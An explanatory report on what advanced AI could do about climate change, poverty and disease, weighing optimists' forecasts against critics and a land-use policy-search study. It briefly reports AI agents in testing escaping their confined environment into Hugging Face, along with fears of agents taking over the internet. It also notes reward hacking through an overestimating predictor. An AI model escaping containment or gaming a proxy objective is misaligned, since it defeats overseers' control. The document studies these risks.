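# Using advanced AI against climate change, poverty and disease: what it can do, what oversight it needs and how it fails

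## Why are climate change, poverty and disease hard to solve, and what could AI do about them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer techniques for doing work that used to need human judgement, such as reading and writing text, recognising images, forecasting and planning. Governments already use it to allocate health care, welfare, housing and visas, according to Filgueiras in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. Many people hope that advanced AI, with proper oversight, will find solutions to climate change, poverty and disease that humans have missed. How realistic this hope is depends partly on what AI can do and partly on why these problems have lasted so long.

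The best-known AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. In late 2026, the strongest also work as AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but the methods for making them do what people intend are still imperfect.

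### The size of the three problems

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, give or take 5.5 billion (Down To Earth, *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, 2026). This measure converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers overshooting 1.5°C unavoidable. Its best remaining path has about an even chance of returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, and requires emissions to fall 18% below the 2025 level by 2030 and 45% below it by 2035 (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). National pledges, if governments kept every one, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and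 11–15% by 2035. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

The standard measure of poverty is the number of people living on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts it at 811 million in 2026, one person in ten. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview gives a figure of about 2.3 billion for 1990 and attributes most of the fall to economic growth in East and South Asia.

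Deaths of children under five come close to a single measure of the diseases that medicine can already prevent or treat, though disease as a whole has no such measure. *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), a joint release by the World Health Organization and other international bodies, reports that an estimated 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns.

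Progress against child deaths and extreme poverty has slowed or stalled. Under-five deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the pace of improvement has dropped by more than 60% since 2015. The share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019, and the World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the progress of 2000–13 had continued. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because people still know how to vaccinate children and how economies grow. More intelligence alone may therefore not restore the earlier pace.

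### Discovery, selection and delivery

A problem can persist because nobody knows a solution (discovery), because people know several but cannot tell which is best (selection), or because they know what to do but do not do it (delivery, which includes the politics of getting agreement and money). Climate change, poverty and disease involve all three obstacles, in different proportions.

Discovery is the difficulty that most resembles a research problem. Returning to 1.5°C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently, which is about eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. UNEP is unsure that this can be done at such a scale, the Mail & Guardian reported. In disease, malaria is the largest killer of children between one month and five years old, and the WHO release lists drug resistance and invasive mosquitoes among the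 obstacles to prevention and treatment. When parasites stop responding to a drug, researchers have to find another. For poverty, the missing discovery is harder to name. Mahler (2026) points out in *Extreme Poverty* that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. Economists can explain in hindsight why East Asia grew, but they have no reliable way to start that growth in a country at war.

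Choosing among policies is less glamorous but probably matters more often. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies, and those aimed at electricity cut emissions by 9% on average compared with a baseline without them, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026). That average doesn't show which policy a government should copy. Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026) reports another UNEP finding, that of 69 large emission cuts in countries or sectors between 2000 and 2020, 63 came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy. This is encouraging, but it covers only cases where emissions fell sharply. To choose well, a government would also need to know how many new policies were not followed by a large cut.

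Governments face a similar choice in reducing poverty. According to World Bank figures, getting more adults in poor households into work, up to a benchmark of 75%, would reduce extreme poverty by a fifth. Raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut it by nearly half. Both estimates assume that a country achieves the change, which may be difficult. In child health, choosing priorities depends on knowing what children die of. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the UN's group for estimating child deaths, fully matches its death counts with causes at each age for the first time. Severe malnutrition directly killed more than 100,000 children aged between one month and five years in 2024, about 5% of deaths at those ages. The true toll is probably higher because death records often miss malnutrition. It also weakens children's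 immunity, so many die of other diseases, and a ministry that ranked its spending by recorded cause of death would therefore spend too little on food.

These problems also persist because solutions that already exist are not fully used. Proven, low-cost measures such as vaccines and skilled care at birth could prevent most of the 4.9 million child deaths, 58% of which occur in sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer families can get them. The World Bank counts 1.5 billion people as highly vulnerable to floods, droughts and other climate hazards because they lack social protection or basic infrastructure. On climate, the United States has left the Paris Agreement, ended tax credits for solar and wind projects and ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

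The obstacles affect one another, so AI that helps with discovery can also help with the rest. Between 2013 and 2025 the world added seven times as much solar power as forecasters had expected in 2015. Cheap panels made the politics easier, since a government that can offer cheaper electricity does not have to ask voters for a sacrifice. This help has limits, though. Mohamed Adow, who directs the think tank Power Shift Africa, complained in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*: "The technology is racing ahead while political leadership is dragging its feet." The World Bank is hopeful about AI but attaches conditions, mostly about delivery. Governments must first close gaps in power supply, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions, according to a press release in Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

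### Wicked problems

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) gives an older and more radical reason to doubt that intelligence will solve these problems. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that problems of social policy differ in kind from the problems science handles well. They called the scientific problems "tame" and the social ones "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. A wicked problem has no agreed definition, no final test of success and no harmless trial runs.

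Mathematics is the clearest contrast, because a computer program can check a proof but not a health budget or a carbon tax. Everyone also agrees on what the mathematical question is. Once a proof is written in a formal language, the program can check it line by line, usually in far less time than it took to find. A failed attempt uses only some electricity, so an AI system can make a huge number of attempts and keep the one that passes. People then need to trust only the checker, not the AI system. This is probably part of why AI has done so well in mathematics.

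Climate change, poverty and disease are hard to solve partly because people disagree about the goals. Rittel and Webber used poverty as an example. If poverty means low income, the cause could be a weak economy, workers' lack of skills or something else. Each answer suggests a different remedy, so how people define the problem partly determines the solution they choose. Even the size of the problem depends on the poverty line, since 811 million people live below $3.00 a day and 3.7 billion live below $8.30. The World Bank's two routes out of poverty also help different people. Extra jobs would mainly benefit households just above the extreme poverty line, while better pay for poor workers would mainly benefit the poorest. No calculation shows which group should come first. In an undated essay, *Will AI replace policymakers?*, María Pérez-Ortiz, who works on AI for sustainable development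 at University College London, compares policymaking with chess and observes that social and ethical considerations are hard to turn into an equation for a machine to optimise. Her remarks on how poorly AI reasons are out of date, but this point still holds because someone would have to define the goal even for an AI that reasons better.

Some goals conflict less than they seem to. For example, the World Bank estimates that ending extreme poverty would add less than 5% to global emissions.

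Feedback on social policy is also slow and ambiguous. UNEP's estimate of emissions for 2025 is about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than for 2024, but the uncertainty on the total is 5.5 billion. Some of that error presumably cancels out because it is the same in both years, but UNEP still could not tell whether emissions were falling, levelling off or reaching a peak. Poverty data arrive later still. The World Bank treats even its 2019 figures as projections, because the household surveys from around that year represent less than half the population of the poorer countries. An AI system that learns from results would have to wait years for them, then work out which of many simultaneous changes had produced them.

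The last difficulty is that nobody can undo the effects of a trial. Rittel and Webber gave the example of a motorway, which a city cannot build as an experiment and then easily correct. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's level would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, and UNEP warns that extra warming raises the risk of irreversible damage to ice sheets, ocean circulation and coral reefs. If a bad plan leaves a district without vaccines for a year, improving the plan later cannot save the children who have already died.

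Large wicked problems contain many tame pieces, so Rittel and Webber's conclusion that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail" seems too strong. A randomised trial, which assigns people or groups by chance to receive an intervention or not, can show whether bed nets prevent malaria, and researchers can stop the trial if it does harm. Research of this kind contributed to much of the fall in child deaths. Deciding how many nets to buy and how many midwives to hire, for which districts and at whose expense, remains a wicked problem. An AI system could have a small part in those decisions or a very large one.

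### How much authority an AI system can have

Suppose that a health ministry has a fixed yearly budget to divide among vaccines, midwives, bed nets and hospitals in several hundred districts.

| Authority of the AI system | What it does with the budget | What officials still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Forecasts births and malaria cases in each district | Draw up a division of the money and decide on it |
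| Recommends | Proposes a division and gives reasons | Accept, change or reject the proposal |
| Decides unless someone objects | Issues a division that takes effect after a week | Look for mistakes and block the division in time |
| Decides alone | Issues a division that takes effect at once | Set rules beforehand and review results afterwards |
| Pursues a goal over time | Tries to lower child deaths: moves money each month, orders supplies, measures results, changes its plan | Set the goal and its limits, and keep a way to stop the system |

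A system that only informs or recommends provides decision support, and a named person keeps the final decision. The other arrangements are forms of delegation, in which the system's output takes effect without a person deciding each case. Delegation begins when the system decides unless someone objects, which is easy to overlook because the minister may read the same document as when it only recommends. If a busy minister ignores that document, no money moves when it is a recommendation, but all of it moves when it is a decision that takes effect after a week without objections.

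When an AI system pursues a goal over many months instead of making a single decision, each month's choices build on earlier ones. An early mistake can therefore grow, and officials may never see one big decision that they could examine. The system also needs a measurable target, such as reducing the number of deaths that clinics record. Such a target is called a proxy objective because it stands in for what people actually want, and the system can meet it without achieving the real aim.

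Many people are open to delegating public decisions to machines. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people in 11 countries, in which 51% of Europeans favoured having fewer members of parliament and giving the seats to an algorithm. Even where officials still sign off, a human signature doesn't guarantee that a human made the decision. Filgueiras argues that recommendations change the situation in which officials act, and gives the example of police officers whose data systems in effect script their actions. A minister who signs several hundred district allocations in an afternoon has formally received advice, but in practice the system may have decided, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

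Oversight should therefore mean that people have the power, information and time to check, correct or stop a system, not just that a person was present. The minister needs the legal and technical means to halt a payment, some account of why one district gets less than its neighbour, and more than an afternoon to check the payments. Pérez-Ortiz illustrates the need for information with two imaginary tools for skin cancer. One only tells the dermatologist whether a mark on the skin is cancerous. The other gives probabilities, highlights the parts of the image that mattered most, and brings up similar cases and relevant literature. The dermatologist can only obey or ignore the first tool, but can use the extra information from the second to find out if it is wrong.

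The pressure to delegate to AI also differs between the obstacles. A system that proposes a new malaria drug needs no authority, because the drug must go through chemists and clinical trials before it reaches patients. Selection usually leaves time for a person to decide, since a ministry sets its budget once a year. Delivery can require millions of small decisions about who gets a payment or a hospital bed. Officials couldn't review each one, so this is where a government has the most reason to accept the system's decisions without checking them.

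## What do the optimists claim, and what would have to be true?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written the fullest account of what AI might do about disease, poverty and climate change. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he describes a world in which everything goes right with AI, and says he doesn't know whether it is realistic. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought this could come as early as 2026. The best systems of late 2026 already fit part of the description, most clearly in mathematics.

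### Marginal returns to intelligence

To work out how much such a system could achieve, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, borrowing an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Five things can keep the returns to intelligence low. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do. Nothing can break the laws of physics.

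Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of experiments and trials. Even if AI made the thinking instant, the drug would still take six years. AI could also run many projects at once, which would produce many more drugs, though each would still take six years. To develop each drug faster, it would have to shorten the experiments, perhaps by inventing better ways to measure what happens in a cell. Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of the other limits over time, and much of his optimism depends on how quickly it does so.

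### Forecasts for disease, poverty and climate

Amodei is most confident about biology, where he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By then, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95% or more, and people might live twice as long.

Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives perhaps more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This example supports him well, because an AI system that has read the whole literature should be good at connecting known facts. He also points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more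 than luck. That evidence is weaker, because successful scientists also attract the best colleagues and equipment. Amodei notes, however, that many of the projects began with little support.

He is less confident about poverty, because economies are hard to predict and depend on human choices, and corruption can make good plans fail. He guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. For incomes, his "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries, twice the rate the most successful East Asian economies achieved. He says this would raise income in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure comes close to China's level, and population growth would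 lower that figure.

Amodei imagines half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made by "AI finance ministers and central bankers". Yet he doubts that governments will or should hand over their economic policy to an AI, so the essay leaves unclear whether these systems would advise governments or make the decisions themselves.

Amodei gives climate change one paragraph, without figures or dates. He expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and laboratory-grown meat until cutting emissions costs so little that many objections to it disappear.

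Other prominent optimists have made similar claims more briefly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that triumphs such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Bill Gates was more cautious in *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023). He expected AI to reduce inequality in health and education, but only if governments and charities paid for it, because market forces alone would probably favour the rich.

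### The five premises

As an argument, the optimistic case needs five premises.

| Premise | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Better policies or technologies exist that people have missed | Cheap measures turn up that work well and that nobody had tried | Searches keep returning to measures that experts already know |
| AI can find them | Drugs and policies that AI proposes succeed more often than those that people propose | AI's successes stay in fields such as mathematics, which need no new data |
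| People can recognise them as better | Experts pick out the good proposals in advance, and trials prove them right | Experts can't tell good proposals from plausible bad ones |
| Institutions will adopt them | Ministries change their budgets within a few years of a good result | Proven measures stay unused |
| Oversight will keep the errors tolerable | Overseers find and correct mistakes before they do much harm | Mistakes hurt many people before anyone can stop them |

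The optimists' argument needs all five premises to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five held would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But a premise can hold in some cases and fail in others. AI could find a malaria vaccine that most countries adopt and a tax reform that no country adopts, so it makes sense to ask where each premise is strong and where it is weak.

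### Missing ideas or missing will

Critics of the first premise can accept that undiscovered solutions exist but argue that they matter little, because the real obstacle is money or political will. For example, a better vaccine is of little use if there is no money to pay a nurse to give it.

Amodei's answer is that better technology can reduce the money and will needed to solve a problem. The fall in the price of solar panels shows that this can happen. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it, whereas a single-dose vaccine would need only one visit. Scientists might even use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. That would take one or a few centrally organised actions instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. But mosquitoes cross borders, so a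 gene drive would need the consent of several governments. New technology helps most when people can buy and use it without waiting for a government to organise anything.

### Finding solutions and recognising them

Many biologists have doubted that AI can transform their field, because analysing old data better doesn't produce new data. Amodei replies that he has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and tells robots or people to run them, not a tool for analysing data.

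The AI industry's spending suggests that data is scarce. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has announced more than $125 million in grants for medical datasets, in Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026). They note that AI has added to knowledge in parts of mathematics that need no new observations, and expect many medical breakthroughs to require more data as well as better models. Biohub, a research charity funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, is leading a $1.8 billion effort to measure how cells respond to changes, according to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push* (2026). Biohub's head of science says that current datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, while an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. He expects to have accurate models within five years.

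More funding can't produce evidence about economic policy the way it can in cell biology. A laboratory can test thousands of cell cultures under controlled conditions, but economists have only about 200 countries to compare.

The same difference affects the third premise, because large effects are easier to recognise than small ones. In a simple trial, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and expects better drugs to pass faster, as the COVID vaccines did. Few policies have effects that large. A cold winter or a recession could easily hide the modest cuts in emissions that UNEP found from electricity policies. A minister may therefore have to judge an AI system's proposal mostly by the reasoning behind it, and a clever system could make a bad plan sound convincing.

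### Slow adoption

The best-known case against the fourth premise comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but slowly. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use software as an example. LLMs are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Diffusion begins when individuals make simple apps with the editor, and could end with software that adapts closely to each user.

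Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, widespread adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly. They also warn that benchmark scores measure progress in methods, so a record score on a medical exam is weak evidence that a clinic would benefit. If they are right, a system that found excellent policies tomorrow might have little effect on child deaths before the 2040s.

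Amodei points out that people generally use new medicines once regulators approve them. He adds that technologies individuals can choose for themselves, such as mobile phones, spread quickly even in poor countries, while those that need a collective decision, such as nuclear power, often stall. Adoption has recently been fast in software, where AI does 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But unlike a health ministry, Anthropic understands the technology unusually well and can test a program in minutes.

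In an essay quoted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to forecasts that treat advanced AI as a cure for everything wrong with human institutions. Amodei now sounds closer to the critics on this point. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Adoption looks like the weakest of the first four premises for anything a government has to decide.

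### Oversight and the change of mind in 2026

The optimists have revised their views most on the fifth premise. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel about what could go wrong. Axios reported that he remained optimistic but thought governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating the risks. In September he called on AI companies to slow down.

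Amodei called for a slowdown partly because of an incident during testing at OpenAI, in which AI agents broke out of their confined environment and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He still maintained that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that he had seen little sense in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023, but now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Altman agreed with him, and Hassabis called Amodei's essay the "right path forward".

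The optimists also proposed ways to improve oversight. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis wants an industry standards body to test the most advanced models before release. These measures may stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but a health minister couldn't use them to check whether a particular budget is wrong.

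Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about control because they expect AI to spread slowly. Aalborg University, which teaches their essay in a course on AI policy, summarises them as arguing that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control. This creates a tension in the optimistic case, because faster adoption brings the benefits sooner but leaves less time to find mistakes. If adoption slows, people may die whom an earlier cure would have saved.

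### Who gains from the optimistic story

Some critics object to the optimists' framing of poverty and disease as problems that persist for lack of intelligence, because it makes the remedy something that AI companies sell. If the cause is a lack of money or fairness, the remedy might be aid, taxes or debt relief, and the companies have no special part to play. The framing could also become an argument against regulation, since any rule that delays AI would seem to delay a cure. Ten charitable foundations promised $500 million over five years to loosen AI developers' hold on the technology, according to The Independent's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* (2025). John Palfrey, who leads one of them, the MacArthur Foundation, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders. Even warnings can serve a company's interests,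 and Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay partly as a "positioning statement".

Amodei anticipated some of this in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies that talk about the benefits of AI can come across as propagandists, and gave this as a reason why Anthropic spoke more about risks. Companies can also point to work that brings in little revenue. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are preparing datasets on local crops and tests of how well AI models perform in farming, and will release both as public goods. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in May 2026 that Anthropic would also help research centres look for drugs for HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, both of which have attracted less commercial research.

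A company with a financial interest in a forecast may still be right, as a vaccine maker may be right that its vaccines work, but that interest is a good reason to give more weight to trials by people who have nothing to sell. It also matters who chooses which problems to work on, because a company may sincerely prefer the ones that suit its product.

### What the companies have pledged

AI companies could also help with the shortage of money. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that could be worth about $250 billion if the company goes public at the expected price, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* (2026). The foundation made its first grants only this year and aims to reach $1 billion in grants by the end of the year, about 0.4% of the stake's potential value. As of September, its largest gift was $100 million to an organisation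 that helps patients get treatment for hepatitis C. Doctors can already cure most cases of the disease, so the gift went towards delivering existing treatments rather than discovering new ones.

Anthropic said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund would receive another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a baseline that Anthropic has yet to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. The company was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At that price, the fund's 5% would be worth $75 billion and the shares promised by the founders $112 billion. But the share price soon fell, and the founders'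 pledges are voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes.

Anthropic has settled very little about how the fund will spend this money. It has mentioned donations to charities, payments to "specific populations" and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, but has not announced who will choose among them. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is exempt from the rule that American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their endowment each year, which would be $3.75 billion on $75 billion. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profit organisations at Cornell University, said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that "transparency is voluntary" under this arrangement. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that the announcement was a commitment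 to "yet-to-be-specified wider goals".

Charities that work on poverty are preparing anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. One was mobile phones, which people need to receive the money, so it has raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more at about $15 each.

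## Has AI found policies that people overlooked?

The optimists' first premise is that people have missed some good policies, and one way to test it is to have a computer search for them. Researchers have done this for land use, pandemic restrictions and income tax, and they often describe the results as discoveries. But a policy can be a discovery in a weaker or stronger sense. It may only score better in a simulation than the simple rules the researchers compared it with. It may surprise experts who have worked on the problem for years. Or a government may try it and find that it works better than what officials would otherwise have done. The hope that AI will help with climate change, poverty and disease depends on policies that pass this last test.

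### How a computer searches for policies

The clearest example is in land-use planning. Forests take carbon out of the air, but people need farmland for food, so a planner has to decide where more trees would do the most good. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that proposes changes in land use for places all over the world. Most of the researchers work at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, a technology company, or at the University of Texas at Austin.

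Nobody can try thousands of plans on real land and wait decades for each result. A simulation called BLUE calculates how much carbon plants and soil gain or lose when land use changes, but it is too slow to run for every plan that a search might consider. Young and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on BLUE's results for land-use changes since 1850. A neural network is a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights. Their network, which they call the predictor, estimates almost instantly what BLUE would calculate. A fast substitute for a simulation is called a surrogate model.

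The method describes every decision by its context, action and outcomes. The context covers one cell on a map of the world, about 28 km across at the equator. It includes the cell's location and size, the year, and the share of its land in each of eight uses, such as cropland, pasture and forest. The action is a change in those shares. The outcomes are the carbon that the land releases or absorbs and the percentage of land that changes use, a rough measure of cost.

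A decision policy D takes a context and returns an action:

D(C) = A

The predictor P takes a context and an action and returns the outcomes:

P(C, A) = O

For example, if a cell is 60% cropland, D might propose turning a third of that cropland into forest, and P would estimate how much carbon the new forest would absorb. D makes a proposal for every cell, so it is a whole strategy rather than a single decision.

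1. Train the predictor on about 39 million examples from 1851 to 2011, and check it on 2.4 million later ones.
2. Create 100 candidate policies, called prescriptors. Each is a very small neural network. Two of them start with behaviour that the researchers chose: one proposes no change at all, and the other proposes as much forest as possible. The rest start with random weights.
3. Let each prescriptor propose changes for the same sample of cells. Use the predictor to estimate the carbon, and calculate how much land would change.
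4. Keep the prescriptors that do best. Make new ones by mixing the weights of two parents and adding small random changes.
5. Repeat for 100 generations.

This is a form of evolution in which the predictor's estimates determine which candidates survive. It ends with several candidates rather than a single winner because the two aims, absorbing carbon and limiting cost, conflict. Turning all farmland into forest, for example, would absorb the most carbon but at an enormous cost.

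The search returns a Pareto front, the set of policies that can't change less land without absorbing less carbon, or absorb more carbon without changing more land. Suppose one policy changes 10% of the land and absorbs 9 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and another changes 12% and absorbs 8. The second drops out because it changes more land and absorbs less carbon. A policy that changes 20% and absorbs 18 tonnes stays on the front because it absorbs more carbon, even though it changes more land. The system only recommends the policies on the front, and a person still has to choose among them.

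### Winning overall while winning almost nowhere

Young and colleagues compared the evolved policies with two simple rules that convert land to forest up to a fixed limit in each cell. One rule takes the same proportion from every other land use. The other, which performed better, starts with the use that gives the largest carbon benefit when forest replaces it, then moves on to the next.

With about 20% of the land changed, one evolved policy averaged −18 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with −14 for the better rule and −12 for the simpler one. The study counts emissions, so a negative number means the land absorbs carbon over the following decades. Yet the evolved policy beat the better rule in only 1 of 24,204 test cells.

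To beat the rule in a cell, the policy had to absorb more carbon there while changing less land. It can fail to do so in almost every cell and still win on average. Suppose, for example, that a country has ten equal plots, two wet and eight dry. Turning a whole plot into forest absorbs 100 tonnes per hectare if it is wet and 50 if it is dry.

| | Each wet plot | Each dry plot | Average of all ten |
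|---|---|---|---|
| Same share everywhere | 20% changed, 20 tonnes | 20% changed, 10 tonnes | 20% changed, 12 tonnes |
| Only the wet plots | 100% changed, 100 tonnes | No change, 0 tonnes | 20% changed, 20 tonnes |

Planting only the wet plots absorbs far more carbon in total. But it doesn't beat the even plan on both carbon and land change in any single plot, because it changes more land in the wet plots and absorbs less carbon in the dry ones. The evolved policy likewise made large changes in regions such as the American Midwest, South-East Asia and the Pampas of South America, and very few in the Sahara or Central Asia. The rules couldn't do this because they had to limit the change in every cell to 35% to keep the average near 20%.

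The study compares whole Pareto fronts by hypervolume, the share of all possible combinations of carbon and land change that a front matches or beats. The evolved policies scored 0.616, the better rule 0.566 and the simpler rule 0.512. The evolved policies beat the better rule by about 9% because they did better in the middle of the range of land change. The rules did slightly better when little land could change. When nearly all of it could, every method planted forest everywhere.

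Concentrating effort where it does the most good is not a new idea. Both of the study's comparison rules applied the same limit everywhere. A harder test would have been a rule that ranks all cells by the carbon absorbed per hectare changed and starts at the top. UT Austin's press release, *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use*, mentions other results that surprised the team, for instance that replacing cropland with forest helps much more than replacing rangeland. But the predictor learned about carbon from BLUE, a simulation into which climate scientists had already built this knowledge. The search can combine known facts in new ways, but it can't discover a fact about soil that BLUE lacks.

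The search also depended on two starting prescriptors that the researchers had designed. Without them, it missed the half of the front with the smallest and most realistic changes, even after ten attempts, and its hypervolume barely reached that of the better rule. The prescriptor that proposed no change was an ancestor of 94% of the policies on the final front.

The carbon estimates may also be wrong, because the winning policy relies on large changes, which are rare in the historical data. A different type of predictor was slightly more accurate on past changes worldwide, but Young and colleagues rejected it because it gave implausibly low estimates for large ones. The neural network matched BLUE on which changes absorb carbon, but the amounts it predicted are less certain. A search that tries thousands of policies will also tend to pick those whose benefits the predictor overestimates,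 which is one route to reward hacking. Running the winning policies through BLUE itself would be a good check.

### Adding food as an aim

The evolved policy got most of its new forest by converting cropland, because neither of its aims involved food. Young and colleagues added a third aim, to change as little cropland as possible, and a starting prescriptor that added forest without converting cropland.

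A simple rule that left all cropland alone did badly on carbon and total land change. The search found policies that beat the better simple rule on carbon, total change and cropland at once. One of them converted slightly less cropland than that rule and more pasture. In general, though, policies that protected more cropland absorbed less carbon or changed more land. Pasture also produces food, but none of the three aims protected it, so a planner who cared about milk and meat would have to notice this and add a fourth aim.

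Young and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. It treats all crops as the same, assumes that changing a hectare costs the same everywhere, and leaves out fires, droughts and future warming. Changing a fifth of the world's land is also unrealistic, since that is more than all present cropland. A planner could more plausibly use the tool for one region at a time. Its plan for one cell in Britain changes 29% of the land, mostly by replacing crops and pasture with forest and rough grazing, and would absorb 26 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

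The tool was the first product of Project Resilience, a volunteer effort to build public AI tools for problems of this kind. The project is hosted by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The researchers are also connecting their method to En-ROADS, a climate simulator that politicians and business leaders already use in workshops. Users of En-ROADS normally adjust policies such as a carbon price and see how the temperature changes. With the new tool, they would choose a temperature and the trade-offs they prefer, and the search would propose the policies.

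### Pandemic restrictions

Much of the same group had earlier used the method on COVID-19. In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) evolved prescriptors that proposed restrictions such as closing schools or banning gatherings. The researchers wanted both few cases and mild restrictions. Their predictor estimated the next day's cases from the previous 21 days of case numbers and restrictions, then used that estimate as input for the following day, up to 90 days ahead.

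In May 2020 the prescriptors favoured strict limits on schools and workplaces, and the researchers suggested alternating the limits over time. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a textbook chapter by the developers, reports that the models often discovered principles a few weeks before they became widely known. But many governments had already closed schools and offices in March, so the basic idea wasn't new. It may also have been wrong. *When schools were open for in-person teaching during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Rotevatn, Nygård and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which closing schools did no more to slow the virus than keeping them open with precautions. By September 2020 the prescriptors had also moved towards keeping schools open.

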